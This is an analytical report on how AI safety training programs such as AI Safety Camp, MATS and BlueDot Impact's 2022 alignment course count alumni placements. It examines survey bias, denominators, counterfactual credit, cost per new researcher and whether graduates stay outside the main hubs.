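# Tracking the careers of alumni from AI safety training programs outside the main hubs

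## What an alumni count measures and what it leaves out

AI safety training programs prepare people for technical research or policy work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They range from weekly reading groups to fellowships of several months. Many track their alumni and publish a placement count, which is the number or share of alumni who work in AI safety at a given date. Programs use this count in donation appeals, recruitment posts and grant applications. For a program far from the field's main employers, it may be the only evidence available about alumni careers.

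### The programs and why they count

Reading groups require the least of their members, a few people who meet once a week, usually for a month or two, to discuss set texts. Local AI safety groups, universities and national organizations in effective altruism (a movement that tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good) run them. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, lists courses by EA Norway, a Russian-speaking group and two French universities, among others. Many European groups now share one course, AI Safety Collab, under the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). Researchers and organizers founded ENAIS because Europe's scattered groups had little contact with each other. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, 2025) describes an early 2026 round with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten. ENAIS handles applications and scheduling,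 local organizers find participants, and facilitators work unpaid.

A bootcamp is an intensive in-person course that lasts about a week. ML4Good, which has run bootcamps in Europe and Latin America, takes about 20 people at a time. Fellowships last several months and usually offer a research mentor and a stipend. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a large fellowship, operates mainly from Berkeley, but its alumni surveys are more detailed than most, so they are a good example of how alumni are counted.

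AI safety employers cluster in a few hubs: the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Berkeley; London together with Oxford and Cambridge; and, for US policy, Washington. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists nearly the same cities, with honorable mentions for Boston, Toronto, New York and Singapore. According to the essay, many AI safety jobs require a move to a hub or at least heavily favor one. A program outside the hubs therefore trains people for a job market that is mostly elsewhere.

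AIS Collab Germany, a reading-group program that ran cohorts in winter 2023 and summer 2024, names three audiences for its report: its own organizers, its partners and funders, and prospective participants. Funders want to know what their money bought. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025), a grant notice, records about $140,000 for the bootcamps. After a round of careers grants, the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, wrote that it had seen "a wide range of how applicants monitor their outcomes" and might help set clearer standards. For recruitment, a good story matters more than a precise one. ENAIS's invitation to local groups cites "strong early-career transitions toward AIS work" but gives no figure. Organizers who want to improve a course need to hear from the people who dropped out, who are the hardest to reach.

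### Collecting the data

An exit survey goes out in the last days of a program, so it records mostly intentions and few new careers. In both AIS Collab Germany cohorts, about a quarter of participants had plans for AI safety work, and for the first cohort those plans could mean an internship or a thesis as well as a long-term career change. Exit surveys also tend to miss anyone who left early. ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week summer course in 2022, got an answer from every graduate by making the survey a condition of the final stipend. Its organizers concede in the ML Safety Scholars retrospective that this tilted the sample toward people who finished, since nobody else had a final stipend to collect. Without such a requirement, the response rate can be very low. About 18 of 63 active participants (29%) answered in the first AIS Collab Germany cohort, and about 8 of 60 (13%) in the second.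 The AIS Collab Germany organizers recommend adding a survey three months after the course.

A follow-up survey can ask about actual jobs, but it is prone to non-response bias, the error that arises when the alumni who answer have different careers from those who do not. Someone who has just joined a safety organization has good news to share and probably still reads the program's messages, while someone who went back to accounting may delete the email. Carolina Oliveira, who then worked at ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that the program tries to reduce this bias by having participants commit to post-bootcamp surveys when they join, although they don't sign anything. In early to mid 2024, MATS received responses from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four programs.

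The remaining method is to look alumni up instead of asking them. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside evaluation of a program that puts newcomers into research teams, traced 101 careers to counter the biases of its own survey. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* combined a survey with a search of LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for signs of safety-motivated work. Tracing covers people who never answer email, but profiles go out of date, independent researchers may have no employer to list, and a common name can make someone impossible to identify. Tracers who find nothing usually record "no safety job", which lowers the count, while crediting everyone at a famous AI company raises it. Tracers also often work for the program, which gives them a reason to favor a higher count.

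### Denominators, dates and definitions

Even with perfect data, the share of alumni who count as successes depends on the denominator. In the winter 2023 cohort of AIS Collab Germany, 118 people applied, 63 came to at least one session and 30 completed the course. If the quarter with career plans means five of the roughly 18 people who answered the survey, they are 28% of respondents, 17% of those who completed the course, 8% of those who ever attended and 4% of applicants. Arb Research reports a wider gap for AI Safety Camp. Four of 24 survey respondents, or 16.7%, called the camp pivotal to their start in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). On the cautious assumption that it was pivotal for no one who didn't respond, the figure falls to 4 of 249, or 1.6%.

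A count of alumni working on AI safety should also account for those who already did so before the program. BlueDot Impact judged that 18 of the 342 people it admitted in 2022 already worked on AI safety, and including them would credit the course with jobs they held before it began.

An alumni count depends on when it is taken, because careers take time to develop. The 2024 MATS survey covered programs from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, so a single percentage combines some respondents who had had two years to find work with others who had had less than one. An early survey includes people who are still looking for jobs. For example, MATS reported that 17% of a later group that stayed on for a MATS extension had found no employment by December 2024. Careers are more settled if the survey is done later, but by then other courses, new friends and a growing job market have also influenced them.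 A survey at any single date will miss people who entered the field and left again.

The definition of "working in AI safety" can change the figure even more. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents qualify if independent alignment research counts, and 49% if only a job or internship does. MATS reported that 61% of its extension group were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Only 6% worked at technical safety organizations, while 33% did independent research and 22% were pursuing a PhD. These shares add up to 61%, so the headline figure presumably includes all three.

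People can also classify their own work differently from how an outsider would. One alumnus told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities, meaning making systems more powerful, but described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Someone tracking alumni only through LinkedIn might well have recorded a safety placement. Estimates of the size of the whole field have the same problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. A staff member at CFI, a research center on the future of intelligence, commented that the 25 full-time equivalents listed for the center cover a very broad range of AI governance, ethics and humanities topics, so the total is probably too high for anyone concerned mainly with the risks of advanced AI.

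### Four claims that rest on one number

Readers of a placement count may take it to support any of these:

1. Alumni of the program work in AI safety.
2. They do so because of the program.
3. The field has gained a worker it would otherwise have lacked.
4. The program's own region has gained one.

A careful count can establish that alumni work in the field. Whether the program caused this depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people and jobs without the program. Programs look for people who already want this kind of work. ML4Good's admission interviews give plans and intentions more weight than technical background, according to Oliveira. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Such people might have done well without any program. If so, their success is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes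 from whom a program admits rather than what it does for them.

*Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* describes how its writer got the idea of a career in AI governance from a book by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, and later found the bootcamp on that organization's job board. If the writer gets a job in the field, both 80,000 Hours and ML4Good have some claim to count it. Attribution, or dividing the credit between programs, gets harder with each additional course. One person commenting on Arb Research's assessment had gone through AI Safety Camp, an introductory course and two rounds of MATS before settling into independent research, so three programs could each list the same career.

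A program may only speed up someone's entry into a field they would have joined anyway. When MATS asked alumni about this effect on publications, 10% said the program had brought one forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These answers are presumably honest, but alumni can only guess what would have happened without the program. The alternative is to compare alumni with similar people who did not attend. Applicants who scored just below the admission cutoff would be the natural choice, because regression discontinuity can estimate a program's effect by comparing them with applicants just above it. None of the 17 programs that Laura Thomas-Walters audited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) had published a comparison group of any kind.

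A program can change someone's life without adding anyone to the field, because the employer might have hired another candidate if the alumnus had not been available. Thomas-Walters counts a placement as field growth only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the role. The second condition looks hard to meet for junior roles. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026, while the whole field had only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. Founders are a partial exception because they create jobs instead of competing for them. One MATS respondent wrote that Apollo Research, a safety organization, would not exist without the program. Independent researchers don't take a job from another candidate, but their grants could have funded someone else's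 project.

The regional claim can fail even where all the others hold. Through hub migration, the movement of people trained elsewhere into jobs located in a hub, the field gains someone but the region that trained them loses them. A program's own region can also be hard to identify. The participant in Lyon is Indian and lives in Germany. Of the 234 people in AI Safety Collab's 2025 course, 32 were in London, more than in any other city, compared with 15 in Paris and 12 in Berlin, according to AIS Collab Germany. Not everyone regards migration as a loss, either. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues for spreading the field out, but allows that concentration may have benefits large enough to make it harmful to draw people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London.

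### An invented bootcamp

A hypothetical bootcamp has 20 alumni. A year later, 12 of them answer a survey, and 6 of those report jobs in AI safety. The program can truthfully say that 50% of respondents work in the field. The share of all alumni could be anywhere from 30% (6 of 20), if none of the 8 non-respondents works in the field, to 70% (14 of 20), if all of them do.

Real surveys leave just as much uncertainty. The 2024 MATS survey had 72 respondents out of an estimated 157 alumni, so its 78% could mean anywhere from roughly 36% to 90% of all alumni, depending on how the others would have answered. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out.

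Someone at the bootcamp then looks up the 8 silent alumni and finds one more safety job, bringing the total to 7, or 35% of the cohort. If the search established whether each of the 8 has a safety job, the true share is 35%. If it found nothing online about the other 7, 35% is a new lower bound and the upper bound stays at 70%.

Suppose 4 of the 7 would have entered the field anyway, so the program added 3. If half of those 3 jobs would otherwise have gone to someone who did them equally well, the expected net gain is 1.5 workers, from a cohort with a published rate of 50%. If the bootcamp also brought the other 4 into the field six months early, it added two person-years of work that the 1.5 doesn't include.

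A survey can record the 12 replies and the 6 reported jobs, and tracing can add the seventh, but no survey can observe the 4. Researchers can ask alumni whether they would have entered the field without the bootcamp, but the answers will be opinions. Alumni can hardly have an informed opinion about whether someone else would have filled their job, since only the employers know who else was on the shortlist. If all 7 had already been on their way into the field, the bootcamp would have added nobody, and its survey would still have shown 50%.

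Where alumni work is at least easy to ask about. If all 3 of the added alumni took jobs in London, the field would still gain 1.5 workers, but the region that trained the alumni would keep none of them.

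## AI Safety Camp: an outside assessment commissioned by the program

AI Safety Camp is a part-time program with no home city in which small teams, mostly of newcomers, spend about three months on an AI safety project. Its organizers paid Arb Research to estimate how many safety researchers the camp had produced and at what cost. In January 2024, Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants had become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. The estimate is supposed to leave out people who would have joined the field anyway, which makes it more useful than a placement count but much harder to get right.

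### From Gran Canaria to video calls

Linda Linsefors had the idea for AI Safety Camp in November 2017, when she went to an effective altruism conference in London hoping to find other safety researchers to work with. The first camp met for ten days in April 2018 in Las Palmas, Gran Canaria. As Linsefors describes it, participants proposed research topics, formed teams around the most popular ones and prepared online for about six weeks before they met. According to the program's statistics on its first ten editions, the first camp had 20 participants and five teams, and cost €11,572.

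The second camp met near Prague that October, and the third in Madrid the following spring. The organizers had planned the fourth for Toronto in May 2020, but the pandemic forced it online. Every later edition has also been online, except for an invitation-only camp of 11 people near Prague in 2022. Meeting online allowed the camp to grow from 22 participants in 2021 to 156 team members in 2025, chosen from 418 applicants.

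Mentors picked the project topics in early 2022, but since 2023 people have applied to lead their own projects. In its invitation for the January–April 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp asked leads for at least ten hours a week. Leads choose their teammates, and each team meets weekly and decides how to spend the rest of its time. Someone with one year of a PhD or an earlier safety program can lead a project without being an established researcher. Linsefors defends this as a way around the shortage of well-known mentors, and says the part-time format is open to people who can't leave a job or a degree.

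Growth has made participants harder to count. In January 2024 the camp announced 130 participants for its ninth edition. Its statistics list 122 team members at the start and 108 at the end. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024) reports 159 participants. Some of these figures presumably include project leads and others don't. For the same number of successes, a success rate based on 108 people would be about 47% higher than one based on 159.

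The share of participants who answer the camp's own feedback form has also fallen. All 20 answered it in Gran Canaria, compared with 19 of 45 in early 2022 and 44 of 122 in 2024. People who don't fill in a form in the last week of a program are unlikely to answer a survey about their careers years later.

### How Arb got to $12,000–30,000

Arb worked from a survey and 101 traced careers. The 16.7% mentioned earlier is four of 24 respondents, who made up just under 10% of the camp's 249 participants. Even with a random sample of 24, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 36%. The respondents were not a random sample, and non-response bias probably raised the figure.

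The traced careers cover about 40% of participants and don't depend on anyone's enthusiasm for the camp, but they can't show whether the camp was the reason for a career. Neither source gives the share of participants who entered the field because of the camp, so the 5–10% must be partly a judgment. That would be 12 to 25 of the 249 participants.

The last step is to divide the cost per participant by that share, which gives the cost per new researcher. If 10% of participants become researchers, the camp pays for 10 participants per researcher, and if 5% do, it pays for 20. If the low end of the published range, $12,000, corresponds to 10% and the high end, $30,000, corresponds to 5%, the camp costs about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant.

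The share matters much more than the cost, so the table keeps the cost at $1,350 per participant, the middle of the implied range, and changes only the share.

| Share of participants added to the field | Where the share comes from | Participants per new researcher | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 6 | $8,100 |
| 10% | Top of Arb's range | 10 | $13,500 |
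| 5% | Bottom of Arb's range | 20 | $27,000 |
| 1.6% | Same four people, if the camp was pivotal for no non-respondent | 62 | $84,000 |

The top and bottom rows use the same four answers, but their costs differ by a factor of ten because the result depends mostly on what one assumes about the 225 people who didn't answer. Arb's 5–10% is a reasonable choice between the extremes, but one could also defend 3%, which would give a cost of $45,000.

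The cost per participant is also less certain than it looks. The camp's statistics mostly give figures lower than Arb's $1,200, such as €579 in Gran Canaria and $383 in 2023. For early 2022 they give $67, which is the $3,013 spent on operations divided by 45 people. These figures evidently leave out the organizers' pay, while Arb's presumably includes at least some of it. But the organizers have also worked for little or no pay. They ran the ninth edition, in early 2024, without funding for their salaries, and AI Safety Camp warned in a fundraising post that January that they could not afford to do so again.

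Remmelt Ellen, who has helped organize nearly every edition of the camp, asked for $300,000 in a late 2024 appeal, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. The money would fund 40 projects with stipends for participants. Ellen expected it to support more than 150 people, or about $2,000 each. At Arb's rate of 5–10%, each new researcher would cost $20,000 to $40,000. A camp without stipends would cost far less, although it might also attract fewer people who need the money.

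### People who were already on their way

Arb acknowledged that participants were already interested in AI safety. Linsefors wrote in 2018 that the camp was for those "already on board with the general ideas" and was not trying to convince anyone. Her account of the first camp reports that at least two participants changed their career plans toward AI safety, while many of the others were already junior researchers or had already made up their minds. Two out of 20 is 10%, the top of Arb's range, but changing a career plan is a weaker outcome than having a career in AI safety.

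Interviews that the camp did not commission gave similar results. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), by an independent alignment researcher, draws on conversations with a sample of participants and mentors. It describes people who had already spent "a year or three" considering alignment and wanted to try something more serious. They mostly valued the camp for what they learned about themselves and for work they could show to employers. The camp seemed to make people more confident that they could contribute, but the writer found it hard to separate this effect from the camp's selection of people whose involvement was already increasing.

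Some interviewees learned that research wasn't for them. A count of new researchers would leave this out, but the writer considers it a success because it saves a person from an unsuitable career and frees a job or a grant for someone else.

For people already on this path, the camp may well have affected when they entered the field more than whether they did. Several alumni described this effect in comments on Ellen's appeal. JJ Hepburn, who attended the third camp and helped organize the fourth, thought it had probably brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months. Ariel Gil, whose organization AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, guessed that without the camp he would have started working in the field at least a year later.

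It is harder to say whether Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research, should count as a new researcher. He thought that without the camp he would likely have taken at least a year longer to find a job in the field, and might plausibly never have found one. If a research career lasts 15 years, an 18-month head start is worth a tenth of one, so it would take ten people like Hepburn to equal one person who would never have entered the field without the camp. Alumni of both kinds can truthfully call the camp pivotal, and if some of Arb's 12 to 25 people would only have been delayed, the cost of each additional researcher is higher than the published range.

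These comments are also a poor sample of alumni, because they appeared under a request for donations and some of the commenters were donors. They do show what the camp's admirers think it did for them, and even admirers often credit the camp with a year or two of their careers rather than the whole career.

### Payment, personal ties and the critics

The camp used Arb's estimate in its January 2024 fundraising post and called it "one preliminary result". Readers soon objected that the camp had paid for it. One commenter thought that evaluators very rarely make strong negative statements about the people who pay them. Another replied that this was a one-off contract. The first answered that people still feel indebted to a client, and that Arb would have other clients to consider. Ellen agreed. Linsefors said that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation and had not tried to influence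 the result, but conceded that outsiders could not know this.

Arb also had personal ties to the camp, since its directors are alumni. According to Ellen, Gavin Leech stepped back and gave the main work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, while Misha Yagudin had attended early editions. Ellen thought all this was enough to take the report "with a grain of salt". Ellen's late-2024 appeal counts Arb among the camp's successes, listing it with the organizations that came out of conversations there and its two founders among the alumni positions.

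None of this shows that Arb distorted its numbers, but the evaluator's independence matters because so much of the result depends on judgment. An evaluator friendly toward the camp could honestly choose 5–10% over 2–4%, and nobody could point to an error. One reader who had first found the criticism helpful later decided that independence was not crucial. I give it more weight than that reader did, but less than I give the 225 missing survey answers.

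One commenter objected that Arb had counted the wrong thing. Because researchers differ enormously in how much they contribute, he wanted to know the total value of the research that recent alumni went on to produce. Among the published papers the camp listed, he found only two from 2022 or later, neither at a top conference. Linsefors replied that the list covered only direct outputs of camp projects, and that most of the benefit comes from what participants learn and do afterward. She agreed that a few very successful alumni matter a great deal, but was unsure how successful they would have been without the camp.

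Grants to camp projects are very uneven. Ellen's appeal lists about $1.4 million that projects received after starting at the camp. Two projects, one on policy for high-risk AI and one on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all, account for about $900,000 of that. An average cost per researcher hides this kind of variation. However, grants measure what funders liked, so a bad project with a large grant would look as successful on this list as a good project with the same grant.

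Oliver Habryka raised the most practical objection. He had considered the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had funded earlier editions, and he felt good about those grants. But he found almost all the project leads and research directions for a later online edition unexciting, and he expected camps after 2021 to be substantially worse than earlier ones. If he was right, a success rate based on past camps would be too high for the next one.

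Linsefors replied in the comments on Ellen's appeal that this was one person's opinion. The camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, so almost anyone will dislike most of the list, but people will disagree about which projects are good. Results for each edition could settle the matter, but in January 2024 it was too early to judge the most relevant one, the 2023 edition. It had 65 team members, more than any edition before it, and had ended only seven months earlier. Counting those people as failures so soon would be unfair to the camp, but leaving them out would mean judging it mostly on a format it no longer used.

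The camp's records could also leave out successes. Bushnaq found that a large follow-up grant to his own project was missing from the camp's spreadsheets until he wrote to Ellen about it. Such omissions lower the count of successes, and there may be others that no alumnus has noticed.

### No second assessment

Arb's figures describe the camp as it was before 2024, and nobody seems to have updated them. Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them, and said a second report would present the results. That report does not appear to have come out, and the camp has published no systematic follow-up of its own. Linsefors said the organizers commissioned Arb partly because they had too few staff to do a proper follow-up themselves. Money has remained tight since.

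The camp has published a list of successes. In a late-2024 appeal, Ellen claims 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 organizations founded by alumni, and notes that these are "just the positions we know about". By my count, the accompanying list of employers contains 29 jobs, at least 16 founders, 7 internships, 4 scholarships and a contract. It is not clear which of these make up the 43. Some, such as the jobs at the campaign group PauseAI, may not be research. The list also includes a job at OpenAI, although the organizers say in the next paragraph that they consider positions there net negative.

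A list like this has no denominator and doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, so it can't replace Arb's estimate. AI Safety Camp (2025) later published the results of the tenth edition project by project. According to the introduction, projects helped team members move into full-time safety work, but no number is given. The camp's statistics list the same feedback scores and costs for the tenth edition as for the ninth, with a note beside them that some fields still need filling in.

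### Which place gains?

In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, a January 2026 appeal to donors, Ellen wrote that hosting researchers outside the Bay Area and London was expanding the field's geographic reach, and mentioned newcomers from India. AI Safety Camp repeated this in a later version of the appeal. Neither version gives the number of participants from India or anywhere else, and the camp's statistics have no breakdown by country.

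The camp plausibly reaches people whom an in-person program in a hub would miss. Joining requires no visa, and when stipends are scarce the camp gives priority to participants in poorer countries. But reaching these people would build up the field in a particular place only if some of them stayed there, or at least kept working with others nearby.

Of the 57 or so known positions that Ellen lists, 28 are at ten organizations with headquarters in London, Oxford or the Bay Area, including Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Some of these alumni may work remotely, and some probably lived in a hub before they joined the camp, so the figure doesn't measure how many moved to a hub. It does suggest that a program outside the hubs can depend on employers inside them for much of its record. Marcel Mir, who joined the ninth edition after a law degree, wrote that he was about to move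 to Brussels for a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which is a success for the camp but not for the place he was leaving.

The online format may also be weak at creating local networks. Since 2020, the camp has asked participants how likely they are to contact each other for help. The average for teammates has stayed between 4.0 and 4.3, presumably out of 5. The average for people on other teams fell from 3.3 in 2020 to 2.5 in 2023 and 2024. Teammates can live on different continents, so the strongest ties the camp creates may not be local.

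The evidence of helping a particular place is somewhat stronger for the early in-person camps. The 2018 Prague camp was a joint effort with the Czech effective altruism association, and the list of alumni positions includes two founders of ACS, a research group in Prague. But people able to host an international research camp may have been able to start a research group without it.

To support a claim about India, the camp would need to record where its participants live when they apply and where they live and work two years later. An alumnus who now does safety research in Bangalore but didn't before the camp would be good evidence. The camp may have several such alumni, but it hasn't published how many.

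## Reading groups: the 2022 AI alignment course and its local successors

In early 2022, organizers in Cambridge offered 342 people a place on an online course in AI alignment. Two years later they tried to look up all 342 and concluded that 123 were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. They estimated that about 20 of the 105 newcomers would not have entered the field without the course. Groups in several countries have since run the same course or a similar one, but few have published anything about their members' careers.

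### A course that other groups could copy

The course grew out of reading groups at EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed the curriculum, and Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi ran the 2022 round. Erwan now heads BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that started in Cambridge in August 2022 and took over the course.

Cambridge is part of a hub, but participants didn't have to live there. In *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, Ngo wrote that the latest round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators "from around the world". According to the organizers, most people in the 2021 round were based outside the UK. The follow-up of the 2022 course has no breakdown by country, so readers can't tell how many of the 123 live in Europe or Asia, or how many moved to a hub for their jobs.

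The curriculum's spread to other groups is easier to document. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes how student groups at Harvard and MIT turned it into eight two-hour meetings, with all the reading done during the meetings, and recommends this version to other in-person groups. *The hasty start of Budapest AI Safety* describes how the group's founder led about ten people through the course in autumn 2022, then launched a local organization in February 2023 using the Harvard and MIT format. The organization later became AI Safety Hungary, and in 2024 its introductory courses still used syllabi based on BlueDot's, according to EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together*. AISIG, a group in Groningen, the Netherlands, advertised an on-site course on AGI safety for spring 2023. In Japan, a member of AI Safety Tokyo has hosted an online study group in Japanese that appears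 to follow BlueDot's introductory and advanced courses.

Some groups have begun to replace BlueDot's readings. AIS Collab Germany recommended them only until its own textbook was ready, and AI Safety Collab now uses the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French center CeSIA.

### From 18 to 123

BlueDot Impact based the starting figure on application forms, which asked applicants for a CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience in AI safety and their career plans. It based the later figure on online searches and an alumni survey in January 2024. It published the results that June in *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) but did not report the survey's response rate.

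| Group | People | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety when admitted | 18 | 5% |
| Entered later, and had wanted to when they applied | 85 | 25% |
| Entered later, but had expressed no such interest | 20 | 6% |
| Not found to be working on AI safety in early 2024 | 219 | 64% |

BlueDot reports that 37% were working on AI safety, but 123 of 342 is 36%. BlueDot may have excluded a few people from the calculation, since a denominator between 329 and 336 would give 37%, or someone may have made a mistake.

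A larger problem is that 342 is the number of people offered a place. BlueDot calls the 123 "graduates" but admits that in 2022 it could not tell whether participants were doing the reading or attending the discussions, because facilitators mostly ignored its attendance form. In the 2021 round, about 71% of participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. If the same was true in 2022, roughly 100 of the 342 attended less than that. The 123 would include someone who never attended but now works in the field, even though the course can't have led to their career.

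The total of 123 people is also surprisingly large. It would be 11% of the field, which had only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 according to the estimate mentioned earlier. Perhaps the course did reach a large part of the next generation of AI safety workers, since there were few alternatives in 2022. But BlueDot was looking for "signs of AI safety-motivated work", which is broader than having a job at a safety organization. Its post originally described the 37% as people "having an impact". BlueDot changed the title after a reader objected that working on AI safety and having an impact are different.

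### How much of the increase came from the course?

The increase of 105 people is 31% of those admitted. Crediting all of it to the course assumes that nobody else among the 342 would have entered the field in those two years without it. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the British government set up its AI Safety Institute a year later, and public interest and the number of jobs both grew. People who had applied for a course on alignment were among the most likely to take those jobs. Even without the course, more than 18 of the 342 would have been in the field by 2024.

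A before-and-after comparison counts some of the field's growth as an effect of the course, so even a course that taught nothing would look better the faster the field grew. Separating the two would require knowing how many similar people entered the field without the course, and BlueDot has not published what happened to the 108 applicants who received no offer.

BlueDot tried to deal with this by asking people what they had planned to do. Eighty-five had already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative ideas about how to get there. The other 20 had intended to do something else or had not planned their careers. After comparing those plans with what the 20 went on to do and reading their survey answers, BlueDot concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course. But at the end of its post, BlueDot credits the course with all 20, or 6% of the people admitted. The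 share would be 3% if "most" means 11, the smallest possible majority.

The cost per person varies widely with who is counted. At roughly £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000 if everyone offered a place counts as a student. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, £7,500 for each of the 20, or £13,700 each if the course made the difference for only 11. The last two figures are about $9,000 and $17,000 at $1.25 to the pound. Arb's range for AI Safety Camp was $12,000 to $30,000, so the two programs may have added people at a similar cost, although both estimates depend heavily on judgments about what alumni would otherwise have done.

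The 20 could be too high. Students with no career plan may well have drifted toward AI safety after ChatGPT came out, even without the course, and those who wrote down another career were still interested enough in alignment to apply. The number could also be too low, because some of the 85 may have exaggerated their plans to get a place, and others would have given up on theirs without the course.

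BlueDot could partly answer this with data it already has. It reports the plans of the 105 people who entered the field, but not of the 219 who apparently didn't. If 170 of these 324 people had said they wanted a career in AI safety, then half of those 170 entered the field, compared with 13% of the rest, and stated plans predicted fairly well who would enter. But if 250 had said so, the shares would be 34% and 27%. Stated plans would then have predicted very little, and it would be hard to justify crediting the course with the 20 while assuming the 85 would have entered anyway.

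Bernardi doubted in 2024 that anyone could settle the question. He wrote that people take a course because they are already interested in its subject, so the organizers will never know which of the participants' later steps were due to the course. That seems too pessimistic if there is a good comparison group, but it fairly describes what BlueDot could learn from its alumni alone.

### The case for counting the other 85

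In their survey answers, the 85 said the course had helped them find suitable roles sooner and be better prepared for them. Without it, some might not have entered the field until 2025. If so, the course increased the number of people working in the field in January 2024, even if it didn't change how many would eventually work there.

The value of this depends on how much sooner they started, and BlueDot gives no figure in months or years. If each of the 85 started a year sooner because of the course, it added 85 person-years of work. The 20 would add 300 if each worked in the field for 15 years, so on these assumptions they account for most of the benefit.

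However, many people in AI safety expect the most important decisions about advanced AI to come soon. Someone who cares only about work done in the next five years would count 100 person-years for the 20, making the two groups nearly equal. Starting a year earlier may also be worth more than working an extra year at the end of a career, because people who join a small field early can train those who arrive later.

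The argument is much weaker if the time gained was short. Three months each would add only 21 person-years across the 85, and fewer if employers had other good candidates. The course deserves credit for acceleration, but adding the 85 to the 20 as if they were the same kind of success overstates what it did.

### What BlueDot claims now

BlueDot Impact has grown since 2022. Its *About us* page reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people, raised $71 million and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. The page also lists 400 participants in the first course in 2022, more than the 342 offers reported in the follow-up. The 400 may include people on a separate governance track.

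BlueDot Impact now tells prospective students on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It does not define an impactful role there, or say which cohorts the figure covers or how many graduates it followed. It also gives no estimate of how many would have found such a role anyway. The 2022 follow-up had real weaknesses, but readers could check its arithmetic and see the reasoning behind its conclusions.

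If the 25% applied to all 10,000 alumni, about 2,500 would have landed impactful roles. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot's alumni are very unlikely to make up almost the whole field, so the 25% must refer to a smaller group, perhaps only people who finished recent courses, or to a broader set of roles. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, and some people presumably take more than one course.

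BlueDot's grants make the figure harder to interpret. It offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. If living on such a grant counts as an impactful role, BlueDot could raise its placement rate by giving out more grants.

BlueDot Impact also claims on a job board that "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Some may have worked there before they took a course, since BlueDot Impact had earlier described its graduates as including people at major AI companies. In the 2022 follow-up, it subtracted the 18 who were already in the field, but the job-board figure has no such correction.

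BlueDot can study its alumni much better than it could in 2022. By 2024 it was recording attendance at each session and asking participants to tick off every reading. It could compare people who finished with people who dropped out early, although those who finish are probably keener to begin with.

### What local groups have published

Local groups mostly publish enrollment figures. The table shows what they report about careers next to the number of people they reached.

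| Group and period | Applied | Took part | Completed | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 118 | 63 | 30 | Plans only |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 83 | 60 | 38 | Plans only |
| AI Safety Collab, 2025 | 372 | 236 | No figure yet | No figure yet |
| AI Safety Hungary, four introductory rounds, autumn 2023 to autumn 2024 | 378 | Incomplete | 69 | "A small number", no count |
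| AI Safety Tokyo, first year | Open meetings | 52 | Not applicable | At least 4 changes of direction |

Even enrollment can be hard to measure. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* lists more than 300 AI Safety Collab students using the textbook in the second quarter of 2025. AIS Collab Germany's report lists 312 acceptances for that year but only 236 people in groups, so the *Impact* figure presumably counts acceptances. *Impact* also lists about 100 students a year at the French universities ENS Paris and Saclay, and a course by AI Safety India that was due to start in mid-2025. These figures show where people use the textbook, but not what they do afterward.

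AIS Collab Germany asked participants what they would have done without the local course. About half in the first cohort and a quarter in the second said they would not have engaged with AI safety, through BlueDot or anyone else. The question makes sense for a local group because many members could have taken BlueDot's free online course instead. But if the percentages refer to the people who answered the survey, they represent about nine people in the first cohort and two in the second. They also measure interest in AI safety, not employment in it.

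In Hungary, applications more than tripled, from 38 in autumn 2023 to 136 a year later, helped by paid advertising on social media. The number of people who completed the course fell from 16 to 14, so a funder who saw only the applications would overestimate the course's growth. The additional applications did give the organizers more people to choose from, and EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary counted 23 participants from the ads whom facilitators considered promising. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* cites the Hungarian group's success as one reason to try similar advertising.

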